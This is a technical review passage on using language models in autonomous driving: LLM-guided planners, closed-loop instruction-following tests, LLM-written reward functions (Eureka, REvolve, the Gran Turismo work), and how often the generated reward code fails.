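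Adding a language model to a planner has had mixed effects on these scores. *KnowDiffuser* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to choose a manoeuvre for the current scene, such as turning left while slowing down, and a diffusion model to turn that choice into a trajectory. It scored 87.50 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 81.25 with IDM traffic, both well below PDM-Closed. In a further test, replacing GPT-4o with two smaller models reduced the score from 81.10 to 65.32 with one and 60.21 with the other, because they kept repeating choices such as "stop" in complex scenes.

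Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, trained a small network to decide whether a planner should consult a 13-billion-parameter language model, reuse its last advice or ignore it. On Hard20, another set of difficult nuPlan scenes, the planner scored 67.28 in IDM traffic with this network, compared with 65.00 when it consulted the model at every step and 64.18 for PDM-Closed. Without the option to ignore the advice, the score fell to 66.71. Ghosh and colleagues had better results with LAD, a language model trained to output a trajectory directly up to 20 times a second. They report the best scores among learned planners on Test14-hard and interPlan.

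### Closed-loop tests of instruction following

None of those scores involves a passenger. Newer tests do, but they mostly evaluate networks that drive directly from camera images and words, the alternative to generated rewards.

The main part of Language2Drive, the paired test by You and colleagues, has 64 pairs of incompatible instructions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each instruction has three wordings, which makes 384 runs per network. The team confirmed that a controller with access to the hidden targets could carry out both instructions in every pair. These were the three best networks by paired success or single-instruction success:

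| Network | Single instructions completed | Both instructions completed | Both completed, weaker criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | 18.23% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 30.73% |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 35.94% |

Results under the weaker criteria suggest that part of the difficulty is finishing a manoeuvre exactly as requested. In a second set of 30 pairs, reconstructed from real roads, one of the eight networks completed a single pair and the rest completed none. Wording also mattered, and no network in CARLA completed both instructions of a pair under all three wordings.

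The failures most relevant to Diffusion-ES involve instructions with several stages. The networks failed all 504 runs in which the instructions required visiting places in a set order, switching to a fallback if some condition held, or returning to a remembered place. In Diffusion-ES, the generated program keeps track of the stages, so the trajectory generator doesn't have to. This is a plausible advantage on such instructions, but You and colleagues did not test such a planner.

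Xie, Zhang and colleagues report much better results on an easier test in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026). Their CARLA-F benchmark has 210 routes with no other traffic and every light green, so the car has no reason to delay or refuse. Each route begins with a speed instruction, followed by a series of turns, lane changes and similar manoeuvres. The score is the share of manoeuvres the car carries out.

| Network, with instructions in words | Left turn | Right turn | Straight on | Lane change left | Lane change right | Average |
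|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 83.6% | 80.4% | 45.9% | 0% | 0% | 52.4% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 92.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 63.6% | 72.4% | 83.0% |

The average also includes instructions to follow the road. SimLingo's high scores on both left and right turns are hard to explain by a fixed habit, unless the road layout often showed which way to turn. SimLingo succeeded at 83% of lane changes when it only had to predict actions, but at none when it had to drive, so good open-loop results may not carry over to driving. Researchers still test instruction following in open loop. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests the LinkVLA network's driving in closed loop, but measures instruction following on SimLingo's prediction dataset.

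SafeDriveVLA works partly like a planner. It matches the words of the instruction to one of six manoeuvres and looks up a typical trajectory for it. A learned world model then predicts what would happen if the car took this trajectory. The network uses that prediction as an input to decide whether to follow the instruction at once, follow it cautiously or override it, and then produces its own trajectory.

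Adding the predictions raised average compliance from 59.8% to 83.0%. Xie and colleagues credit the network's ability to predict the outcome, but some of the gain may come from the keyword matching, which gives the network the requested manoeuvre in a form other than words. The six manoeuvres also limit what a passenger can ask for, since none of them refers to a particular car. SafeDriveVLA is also weak at following requests about speed, whereas a reward program can set a speed limit in one line. It missed the requested speed by 4.28 metres per second on average, compared with 1.44 for SimLingo. The error was 2.62 without the decision step and the predictions. The decision step, which makes the network more cautious, raised it to 4.05, and the predictions raised it to 4.28 because they start from typical trajectories that carry no information about the requested speed.

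More training data did not solve the problem. When Xie and colleagues trained a basic version of their network on five times as much recorded driving, its compliance fell from 65.3% to 55.1%, although it became safer on a separate test with dangerous instructions. Yang and colleagues' scene-conditioned generator had a similar weakness with unusual manoeuvres.

The separate test has 150 routes on which the instruction becomes dangerous at a critical moment, such as an order to keep driving at 8 metres per second when something blocks the lane. SimLingo had 66 collisions in its normal mode and 166 when prompted to prioritise instructions, while SafeDriveVLA had 38. These results should be read together with those from CARLA-F, because a network would score well here by ignoring every instruction and well on CARLA-F by obeying them all. Diffusion-ES relies on its base reward to outweigh a dangerous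 request, but none of its eight tasks tested this.

A direct comparison between the two approaches would also have to give them the same information. Diffusion-ES received numbered lanes and nearly exact positions for every vehicle, whereas the networks in Language2Drive and CARLA-F had to find the relevant car or lane in camera images. *doPlan* could be used to test both approaches because it attaches passenger instructions to nuPlan recordings. Of its 851 instructions that ask only for a left or right turn, 612 have a matching turn in the recording. Most of the requested turns lie beyond the few seconds that a network predicts, so a system has to remember the request until the car reaches the junction. A reward program can do this by waiting at a `yield`, if the language model has written the right condition for continuing.

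## Training a policy on the generated reward instead

Engineers can instead train a policy on the generated reward in simulation, so the car doesn't have to search for the best trajectory while driving. Training also shows what behaviour the reward produces, so a language model can revise the reward before anyone rides in the car.

### Eureka's loop

Most of the driving studies adapt Eureka, a loop first used on simulated robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, ran it as follows:

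1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's variables, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. Trial-and-error training produces a policy for each function that runs.
3. A fitness function, which engineers wrote beforehand to measure success at the task, scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward and a record of how its terms and the fitness score changed during training, then writes 16 revised versions.
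5. After five rounds, the search returns the best reward it has found.

One search can train 80 policies, and the team ran five searches per task. The training record helps because a fitness score doesn't show which reward term is at fault. For example, if a comfort term barely changes during training, the policy is not learning from it, and the term may need a different scale. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

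Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 robot tasks, none of which involved driving. The paper's claim that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks" apparently comes from this result, in which case the 83% would include ties.

Driving also lacks the simple fitness function that Eureka needs. Engineers can easily check whether a robot hand has turned a cup, but a fitness function for good driving has to balance safety, progress and comfort, which is the problem the reward was supposed to solve. As an alternative to a fitness function, Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of the 20 people they asked preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower.

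### Highway driving and REvolve

*Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to highway-env, a simple driving simulator. Claude 3 Haiku wrote and revised the rewards over five rounds. In one revision, it replaced the minimum of the collision, speed and lane terms with a weighted sum. Under the minimum, a car whose lane score is lowest gains nothing by improving its speed, so the sum probably gave the policy more to learn from.

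Across three traffic settings with 100 scenes each, the success rate of policies trained on the generated reward averaged 22% higher than that of policies trained on the simulator's hand-written reward. Success meant only making 40 decisions without a collision. High speed was also part of the task description, but the comparison doesn't include speed, so slower driving could explain some of the gain.

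*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) used people's judgements instead of a fitness function. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 rewards in each of seven generations. Policies trained on these rewards had to drive smoothly through a simulated neighbourhood for 1,000 steps, at 9 to 10.5 metres per second and without crashing. In every generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips. They picked the better driving in each pair and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work.

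The comparisons set a rating σ for each policy, using the Elo system from chess:

$$\sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\left(f - \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}\right).$$

Here f is 1 if policy A wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. The fraction is A's expected result, so beating a highly rated policy earns more points than beating a low-rated one.

Eureka revises only the best reward from each round. REvolve keeps a population of good rewards, and GPT-4 either changes one term in a reward or combines terms from two of them. This makes the search less likely to settle too early on one idea.

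A new group of people rated the final policies. The team also trained new policies with the best rewards in a setting with busier traffic:

| Driver | Elo rating, original setting | Steps completed out of 1,000, busier traffic | Fitness score, busier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Policy trained on REvolve's reward | 1575 | 135 | 0.68 |
| Policy trained on Eureka's reward, with human feedback | 1499 | 99 | 0.57 |
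| Policy trained on an expert's reward | 1397 | 71 | 0.48 |

An 11-point gap in Elo means that people should prefer the REvolve policy to the human driver about 48% of the time. In busier traffic, however, the policy lasted only 135 steps on average. Hazra and colleagues suspect that its vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, which a better reward might not fix. The human drove for more than seven times as many steps, but the team's hand-written fitness score differs little between the two, at 0.68 for the policy and 0.75 for the human.

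The best reward, as printed in the paper, also has a flaw that would be hard to spot from videos. It adds terms for speed, road position and smooth steering, then limits the total to between −1 and 1. Between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, the speed term alone is at least 1.5, so staying central and steering smoothly add nothing to the total. The penalties of −100 for a collision and −10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second both become −1. A crash also ends the run, so the car gets no later rewards, which is presumably why the policy still learned to avoid crashes.

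### Gran Turismo without a ground-truth score

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, also worked without a fitness function, but they used AI models for most of the judging. The goal they gave was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each search had four rounds:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter chose five of them for training.
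2. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of the five trained agents. It received 15-second clips from up to the first three minutes of each agent's race, together with data such as the car's speed and position, and described how the agents differed.
3. A language model read the descriptions for each pair and chose the better agent.
4. A statistical model ranked the agents from these ten choices.
5. A person watched the top agent and wrote comments for GPT-4o to use in the next round.

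The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength b so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}$$

fits the choices as well as possible. One search needed a person to review only four agents, whereas REvolve used about 1,400 human comparisons.

The automated choices matched 74% of those made by people who knew the game, close to the 79% agreement among the people. Agreement was 71% without the video and 63% with the video alone, so the judging relied mostly on the numerical data.

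The filter was less useful. It ranked new rewards by how well they agreed with earlier choices between agents, but it needed about 100 choices to be reliable, and each search collected at most 40. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues concede that it probably didn't help much.

They compared the results with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, whose reward experts had refined over time. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in cars. To count as valid, an agent could spend no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five trained copies of Sophy. The team ran each version of the search ten times:

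| Version | Valid agents | Agents with a better average finish than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full method, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The clearest result is the drop from ten valid agents to three when a language model wrote the comments instead of a person. The advantage over Sophy is less certain, because three wins against one in ten runs could easily be chance. The team picked the winning agents with a hand-made evaluation after training, and someone without one wouldn't know which of the ten agents to use. All the tests used one car on one track.

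All 200 rewards that the team analysed had terms for collisions, staying on the track and progress, and they differed mainly in their weights. After retuning, almost all of them ranked driving nearly the same way as the best reward did. Choosing the weights was the hard part, as it was for the planners whose weights a language model sets. When the team retuned one of the weaker rewards, the agent finished higher but collided more.

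*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a way to learn such weights from preferences, also in Gran Turismo. For fast driving, the method raised the progress weight from 1.0 to 7.0, which substantially improved time-trial performance. For cautious driving, it raised the collision weight from 0.5 to 2.4, and the agents finished significantly lower.

The reward search also produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted as much as possible. Each behaviour took one run, but the team judged the results only by watching them.

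### Later versions of the loop

Later work has tried to avoid training every policy from scratch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes LaRes, a method that rescores one shared store of past experience under each reward so that all the policies can learn from it.

Some teams train fewer policies by testing fewer candidate rewards. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a Eureka-style baseline using GPT-6 Astra with two rounds of two candidates, so each search trained four policies instead of 80.

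Newer language models still need feedback on the rewards they write. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised the reward for a policy that steers through bends in the CARLA simulator. The first revision improved some steering measures but reduced the car's progress, so the reward needed further changes.

### Scoring each action directly

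A language model can also score the driving directly instead of writing reward code. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tested this in the highway-env simulator with two small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. After each action in training, the model received the car's speed and its time to collision in the current lane, from before and after the action, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The training program combined this score with the simulator's reward. The trained policy drove without the language model.

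For comparison, the team also had the models choose every driving action. These are the results on the standard highway, where the trained policies had 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means at least 30.

| Method | Drives without a collision | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the simulator's reward | 89% | 0.68 |
| Gemma chooses every action | 91% | 0.07 |
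| Qwen chooses every action | 87% | 0.23 |
| Policy trained with Gemma's scores added | 95% | 0.23 |
| Policy trained with Qwen's scores added | 91% | 0.32 |

The highest success rate for a model choosing actions was 94%, which Gemma reached on a faster-running version of the highway. Its speed score there was 0.05, and it never changed lanes. The prompt set a target of about 30 metres per second when safe, but it also prioritised safety and allowed the models to slow down when unsure.

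The simulator also makes slow driving look safer than it is, because the other cars pull ahead of a slow car and leave it with little traffic to hit. Han and colleagues measured their collision-only success rate in the same simulator, so it may have the same problem.

Anvar and colleagues tried three ways of combining a model's score s with the simulator's reward R, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One added them and another averaged them. The third subtracted 0.5 from s, added R and rescaled the total to the range from 0 to 1, which gives

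$$\frac{(R + s - 0.5) + 0.5}{2} = \frac{R+s}{2}.$$

The third method gives the same score as the average, and the plain sum is twice as large. All three methods therefore rank behaviour the same way. Yet on the standard highway with 50,000 training steps, the policy trained with Qwen's scores avoided collisions in 57% of drives with the average and 80% with the third method. If the code matches the description, that gap comes from chance in training or in the model's answers. The improvement from 89% to 95% with Gemma's scores is much smaller, so it is weak evidence that the scores made driving safer.

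The evidence that Gemma is biased towards caution is stronger. Six policies trained with Gemma's scores each drove in three road settings, and all 18 speed scores were below 0.5. The policies trained without a language model never scored below 0.64. These tests don't show whether today's much larger models have the same bias.

Larger models would take longer to score each action, but this need not slow the simulation. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a training system that calculates rewards from vision-language models separately from the simulated driving.

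### Choosing among trained styles

In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the driving styles in advance and used a language model only to choose between them. Their diffusion planner has four interchangeable output layers, called base, aggressive, conservative and comfortable. They first trained the planner on recorded driving, then adjusted each output layer with a hand-written reward based on speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. On 1,000 requests with known answers, three language models chose the right style about 97% of the time.

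| Style | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) | Collisions in 2,000 open-loop scenes | nuPlan Val14 score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.59 | 2.66 | 0.85% | 88.73 |
| Aggressive | 12.50 | 2.43 | 1.20% | 82.63 |
| Conservative | 9.57 | 2.58 | 0.90% | 85.51 |
| Comfortable | 11.03 | 1.85 | 1.10% | 88.72 |

The comfortable style reduced jerk by 30% compared with the base style while barely lowering the nuPlan score. This is better evidence of a smoother ride than the Delft planner's test with a dizzy passenger, although the jerk figures come from planned trajectories in open loop. The collision rates work out to 17 to 24 collisions per style, too few to rank the styles by safety.

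Too much training on a style can make the driving worse. When Fan and colleagues used a reward that directly favoured low speed and gentle acceleration, 20 rounds of training reduced the average speed from 5.0 to 4.1 metres per second and the nuPlan score on a set of 100 scenes from 93 to 62. Engineers can see this decline and stop training early.

### Training compared with searching on the road

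Training is far too slow for most requests that come up during a drive. Each generation of REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics cards, so seven generations would take about two weeks. A full-length Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days to train, and at that rate each shorter training round would take about two days. The language model on the small race car changed the controller's settings within seconds, and choosing an already trained style takes only one call to a language model.

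Training a policy makes more sense for a behaviour that many cars will use for years, such as a comfortable driving style. The manufacturer trains the policy once, while a planner that searches has to repeat the search in every car at every step. Training a policy to let car 8 pass would be a waste, because the situation would be over long before the policy was ready.

A trained policy usually responds faster on the road because it doesn't have to compare candidate trajectories. Even the reduced version of Diffusion-ES needs half a second per planning step. The Delft planner and TOAD search much faster, but they start from a much narrower set of trajectories, so they may not be able to weave across several lanes when asked.

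Both approaches depend on assumptions about other drivers. A searching planner uses an explicit forecast, which engineers can replace and a passenger can correct. A policy doesn't need a separate forecast because it learns how others respond from many simulated encounters. This can work well when the simulated traffic is realistic. Otherwise, the policy learns something false, for example that slow driving makes the surrounding traffic disappear, and correcting it requires more training.

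A trained policy is easier to test before passengers use it. Engineers can run it through thousands of scenes and reject it if it drives badly. With online optimisation, they can test the planner and its base reward in advance, but a newly written reward may be used for the first time on the road unless the system simulates it beforehand. Testing a policy can still miss problems, as the REvolve reward's poor results in busier traffic show.

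Some newer systems combine the advantages of both by training one policy for many different rewards. During training, the reward weights change from one simulated drive to the next, and the policy receives them as an input. After training, engineers can change the driving style by entering different weights, with no search or retraining. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses this method to select a "careful-driver" setting, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses it to create traffic with different driving styles.

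In *CoPark* (2026), a parking policy succeeded in 75.3% of attempts and collided in 2.0% on its safest setting. On its most aggressive setting, it succeeded in 89.1% and collided in 8.7%. A language model could choose the reward weights for these settings from a passenger's request, although none of the three papers reports testing this. The policy would then respond almost as soon as the model answered, and engineers could test the whole range of weights beforehand. However, the reward would still have only the terms used in training, so a passenger could ask for more caution but could not tell the car to wait until car 4 has passed.

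## Errors in the generated code, and how often they occur

Planning with a generated reward and training on one both depend on the language model writing correct code. Sometimes the program crashes, and sometimes it runs but doesn't match the instruction. The published prompt for Diffusion-ES contains an example of each. A program can also match the instruction and still lead to bad driving, but that is a separate problem.

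### Two mistakes in the Diffusion-ES prompt

One of the 24 worked examples that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 tells the car to move to the right lane once car 2 is slower than the speed limit. These lines decide when to move, with a comment in place of the line that looks up car 2:

```python
def speed_exceeds_limit():
    # (look up car 2)
    return vehicle.speed < speed_limit
while speed_exceeds_limit():
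    yield
```

The function's name contradicts its test. It returns true when car 2 is below the limit, so the program waits while car 2 is slow and changes lane when car 2 speeds up, which is the reverse of what the passenger asked for. Changing `<` to `>=` would fix the mistake, but it is easy to overlook because the program runs without an error message and the function's name is plausible.

Another instruction tells the car to stay in its lane if a car in the left lane is going faster than 5 metres per second. Here are the relevant lines, with comments added:

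```python
if any([vehicle.speed > 5.0 for vehicle in vehicles_in_left_lane]):
    # Python runs the next line only if there is a fast car
    done = self.follow_lane(self.current_lane)
# Python always runs the loop
while not done():
    yield
```

If there is no fast car, Python skips the line that defines `done` and stops with an error when it reaches the loop. The loop should be indented under the `if`, as it is in a similar example about yielding to car 1. A test in a scene with a fast car on the left would not reveal the problem.

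A third example may also be wrong. The instruction is to stay in the current lane and stop following it if the speed exceeds 2.0. The program waits until either `done()` is true or the car exceeds that speed. If `done()` checks whether the car has reached the lane, it is true from the start because the car is already in it, and the program stops following the lane immediately at any speed.

Yang and colleagues did not measure whether these examples affected the programs GPT-4 wrote. The reversed test is the most worrying because, of the prompt's three examples containing the word "once", it is in the only one where a lane change follows. Three of the eight test instructions ask for a lane change of this kind. If GPT-4 had copied the reversal when writing the overtaking program, the program would wait while the ego vehicle was ahead of car 4. The ego vehicle starts behind car 4, so the wait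 would end immediately and the ego vehicle would move back without overtaking. GPT-4 may well have followed the two correct examples instead.

### Programs that do not run

The two flawed examples come from a prompt, so they provide little evidence of how often a language model makes such mistakes itself. Early figures come from simulated robots. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, compared four methods on 12 tasks, such as opening a drawer and turning on a tap. All four used a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Two of them, Language to Rewards and Eureka, were described earlier. In the third, Text2Reward, the model writes a complete reward from a description of the robot and the task. The fourth, the team's own CARD, adds two rounds of revision based on automatic feedback.

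| Method | What the language model writes | Programs that failed to run | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Coefficients for ready-made terms | 6% | 0–31% |
| CARD | A complete reward, then revisions | 12% | 0–57% |
| Eureka | A complete reward, then revisions | 17% | 5–32% |
| Text2Reward | A complete reward, once | 48% | 25–88% |

Sun and colleagues say Language to Rewards has a low error rate because the model only chooses coefficients for existing functions, which gives it few chances to misuse a variable. But they built those functions from reward terms that human experts had written for the same tasks, so people had already done the part where most errors occur. The 6% error rate therefore measures how reliably GPT-4 could use good components that people had to write first.

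This supports the designs in which a language model sets the weights of a driving planner. Diffusion-ES is an intermediate case, because its engineers wrote the reward terms but GPT-4 writes the conditions and loops that switch them on and off. Both clear mistakes in the prompt are in those conditions and loops.

The failed Text2Reward programs often used undefined variables or ignored the required template. CARD's prompt labels each variable with its type and a short explanation, which may have prevented some of these errors. But the failure rates are hard to compare, because the figures for CARD and Eureka include revisions of earlier programs, while every Text2Reward program was a first attempt. The difference between CARD and Eureka is also unreliable, because CARD's programs failed less often on one set of six tasks (7% against 24%) but more often on the other (18% against 10%).

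Crashes are the easiest errors to handle because the computer reports them. CARD briefly tests each program and generates a replacement for any that fail, up to ten times. If failures were independent, a 48% failure rate would leave 11% of requests without a working program after three attempts, and a 12% rate would leave 0.2%. In practice, failures cluster in particular tasks. For unlocking a door, 88% of Text2Reward's programs failed, so all three attempts would fail about two-thirds of the time. In a car, each attempt would also add to the passenger's wait.

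Code from newer models crashes less often, although the improvement is uneven. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave three newer models a prompt that fully documented the available information. The checking software accepted all 156 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, but rejected 29 of 109 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of these rejections came from not following the required format. In 14 cases the software could not find the reward function in the answer, and in 11 the program imported a library, which the prompt forbade. Only one program used an undefined variable.

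### Repeated bonuses and misread interfaces

Wang and colleagues focused mainly on programs that run but teach the wrong behaviour. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. In DoorKey 8×8, for example, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game gives a reward only at the goal, which an untrained agent almost never reaches by chance, so they had the language model write extra rewards for useful steps along the way.

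In the main tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards from a fairly brief description of the game. The team read through the results and found two common errors.

The first error is a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, which Wang and colleagues call "reward flooding". One program for the game DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the game only about 5% of the time. Another program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door.

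The other common error is misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, so 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward". Haiku sometimes got these numbers wrong, or relied on information that the game does not provide. A program that confuses two actions may run without an error but reward the wrong action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to make a difference.

The table shows how often agents succeeded at the end of training. Each figure averages ten runs, and in the two Haiku columns each run had its own generated reward.

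| Game | No extra reward | Haiku, one attempt | Haiku, up to three revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better with no extra reward than with a generated one, even after revisions. This suggests that in driving, where the base reward already works reasonably well, adding a badly written term can be worse than ignoring the request.

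### How much depends on the particular program

The success rate for a single attempt at DoorKey averaged 58.3% across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that average, so most agents must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues took five of Haiku's rewards and trained an agent on each one five times, with different random seeds. For DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). Nearly every agent learned the game with a good reward, and more training would not have made up for a bad one.

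The result was much less clear elsewhere. In KeyCorridor, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 50% of the variation, but the interval ran from 0% to 90%. For a simulated hopping robot, it accounted for only 7%. Even so, a developer who sees one generated reward work learns little about whether the next one will. LEARN-Opt, an automated reward-design system described in November 2025, led to the similar conclusion that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs.

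### Revising the reward, or writing a better prompt

In the main tests, each revision began with a short training run of 500 games, after which software calculated the agent's success rate and average reward and applied some simple rules. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, for example, it warned Haiku that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the game. Haiku received this warning along with its previous code, the results and a standing list of common mistakes. In one DoorKey run, success in the short tests rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and an agent fully trained on the final version reached 99%.

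Wang and colleagues removed parts of this feedback to see which ones mattered:

| What Haiku received with its old code | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement came with the list. The warnings may also have helped, but the differences between the last two rows are small compared with the variation between runs. The list is the same for every program and does not depend on training results, so engineers could put it in the first prompt and perhaps avoid many errors.

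The team tested this idea with all three newer models. The first prompt now included the list and a complete description of the interface. Each first attempt was then compared with a revised version of the same program:

| Model | Game | First attempt | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
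| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

In both games, Haiku's first attempts scored about 21 points higher with the better prompt than in the main tests. Average success rose after revision in five of the six comparisons and fell in the other. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the added chance of a false positive across six comparisons.

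With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten runs and made no difference to the other six. The statistical test ignores ties, and with only four untied runs its smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before the correction, so the test could not have detected this kind of improvement, and its result does not show that revision is useless.

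The 86.7% for KeyCorridor in the main tests looks lucky. Haiku's revised rewards reached only 46.5% with the better prompt, and when the team repeated the original method on five seeds or fewer for other checks, the averages ranged from 35% to 71%. The DoorKey result replicated much better.

Automatic warnings can also make a good reward worse. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping robots, which have no fixed goal to reach, the software always recorded a success rate of zero. It therefore warned every time that the agent was exploiting the reward, and Haiku removed helpful terms in response. Many driving requests, such as "drive more gently", also have no clear finishing point, and a system that measured their success rate could make the same mistake.

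### Editing the weights of a driving planner

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably language models change the settings of a driving planner. The planner, Frenetix, samples many trajectories and compares them using 13 cost weights. In one part of the study, ten language-model set-ups received 200 written requests and had to return a complete new settings file. Of these, 71 named a driving style, 69 gave values for particular weights and 51 did both. The other nine asked for a weight that does not exist, and the model was supposed to refuse them.

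An edit counted as correct only if every number in the file was right. The team varied how much the prompt explained:

| Prompt | Correct edits, GPT-5.4-mini | Correct refusals, GPT-5.4-mini | Correct edits, all ten set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and current file only | 36.1% | 0 of 9 | 35.6–36.1% |
| Plus format and rules | 100% | 4 of 9 | 96.9–100% |
| Plus format, rules and reasoning steps | 100% | 7 of 9 | 97.4–100% |
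| Plus format, rules and worked examples | 100% | 9 of 9 | 95.8–100% |

With the shortest prompt, GPT-5.4-mini set every explicitly requested weight correctly but got none of the named styles right. This suggests that the 36% consists of the requests that gave only explicit values. There were 69 of these among the 191 requests that called for an edit, or 36.1%, which matches the score exactly. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that the 36% consists of requests for which the original file was already correct.

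The short prompt presumably did not specify the numbers for each style, and no model could have guessed them all, so the jump to 100% shows the effect of supplying missing information. The result is still useful in practice, because a request such as "drive safely" has no correct set of weights until an engineer defines one.

The refusals are a better test of judgement, although nine requests are very few. Five set-ups refused all nine when the prompt contained only the format and rules, and all ten did once it contained worked examples. GPT-5.4-mini was among those that needed the examples. A model that does not refuse may change some other weight and leave the passenger believing that the car has understood.

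None of the 24 examples in the Diffusion-ES prompt shows a refusal. There is no function for gentler braking, so if a passenger asked for it, GPT-4 would have to call an unsuitable function or invent one. An invented function would at least cause a visible error.

Gao and colleagues ran all 191 files that GPT-5.4-mini produced from the fullest prompt. Every file matched its request, but only 155 runs ended without a crash. They also asked a model to improve the planner's default weights. In 400 scenes, the share of successful drives rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, and collisions fell from 19.0% to 8.4%, though the other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the ego vehicle. The model gave the same weights in all 15 attempts with its randomness setting at zero. This consistency makes a system easier to test, but it also means that repeating a request would not correct a mistake.

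### From games and robots to driving

The findings on interface errors are the most likely to carry over from one domain to another, because these errors depend on what the model has been told about the available functions and hardly at all on whether those functions control a robot arm or a car. Fuller descriptions were associated with fewer errors in the grid games and in Frenetix, and possibly in Sun and colleagues' robot tests. The Diffusion-ES prompt doesn't document its functions, so any mistakes in its examples matter more.

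The success rates from the games do not apply to driving, because an agent in DoorKey learns almost nothing without the extra reward, whereas Diffusion-ES drives competently on its base reward alone. With a faulty program, the car would often just fail to perform the requested manoeuvre. It could also do something more harmful, such as move into a lane at the wrong time, but the game results do not show how often this would happen.

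Repeated bonuses are a clear risk when engineers train a driving policy, since the process is the same as in the games. The problem takes a different form in a planner such as Diffusion-ES, where all the candidate trajectories last eight seconds, so none scores higher by delaying the end of the drive. But if a program added a bonus for every moment spent beside car 4, a car that was supposed to overtake might stay there.

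Giving each bonus only once, the usual remedy in the games, could make the car postpone the manoeuvre every time it replans. A trajectory that earned the bonus in the eighth second would score as well as one that earned it in the first. Partial credit for getting closer to the target lane reduces this risk, provided that moving over sooner scores higher.

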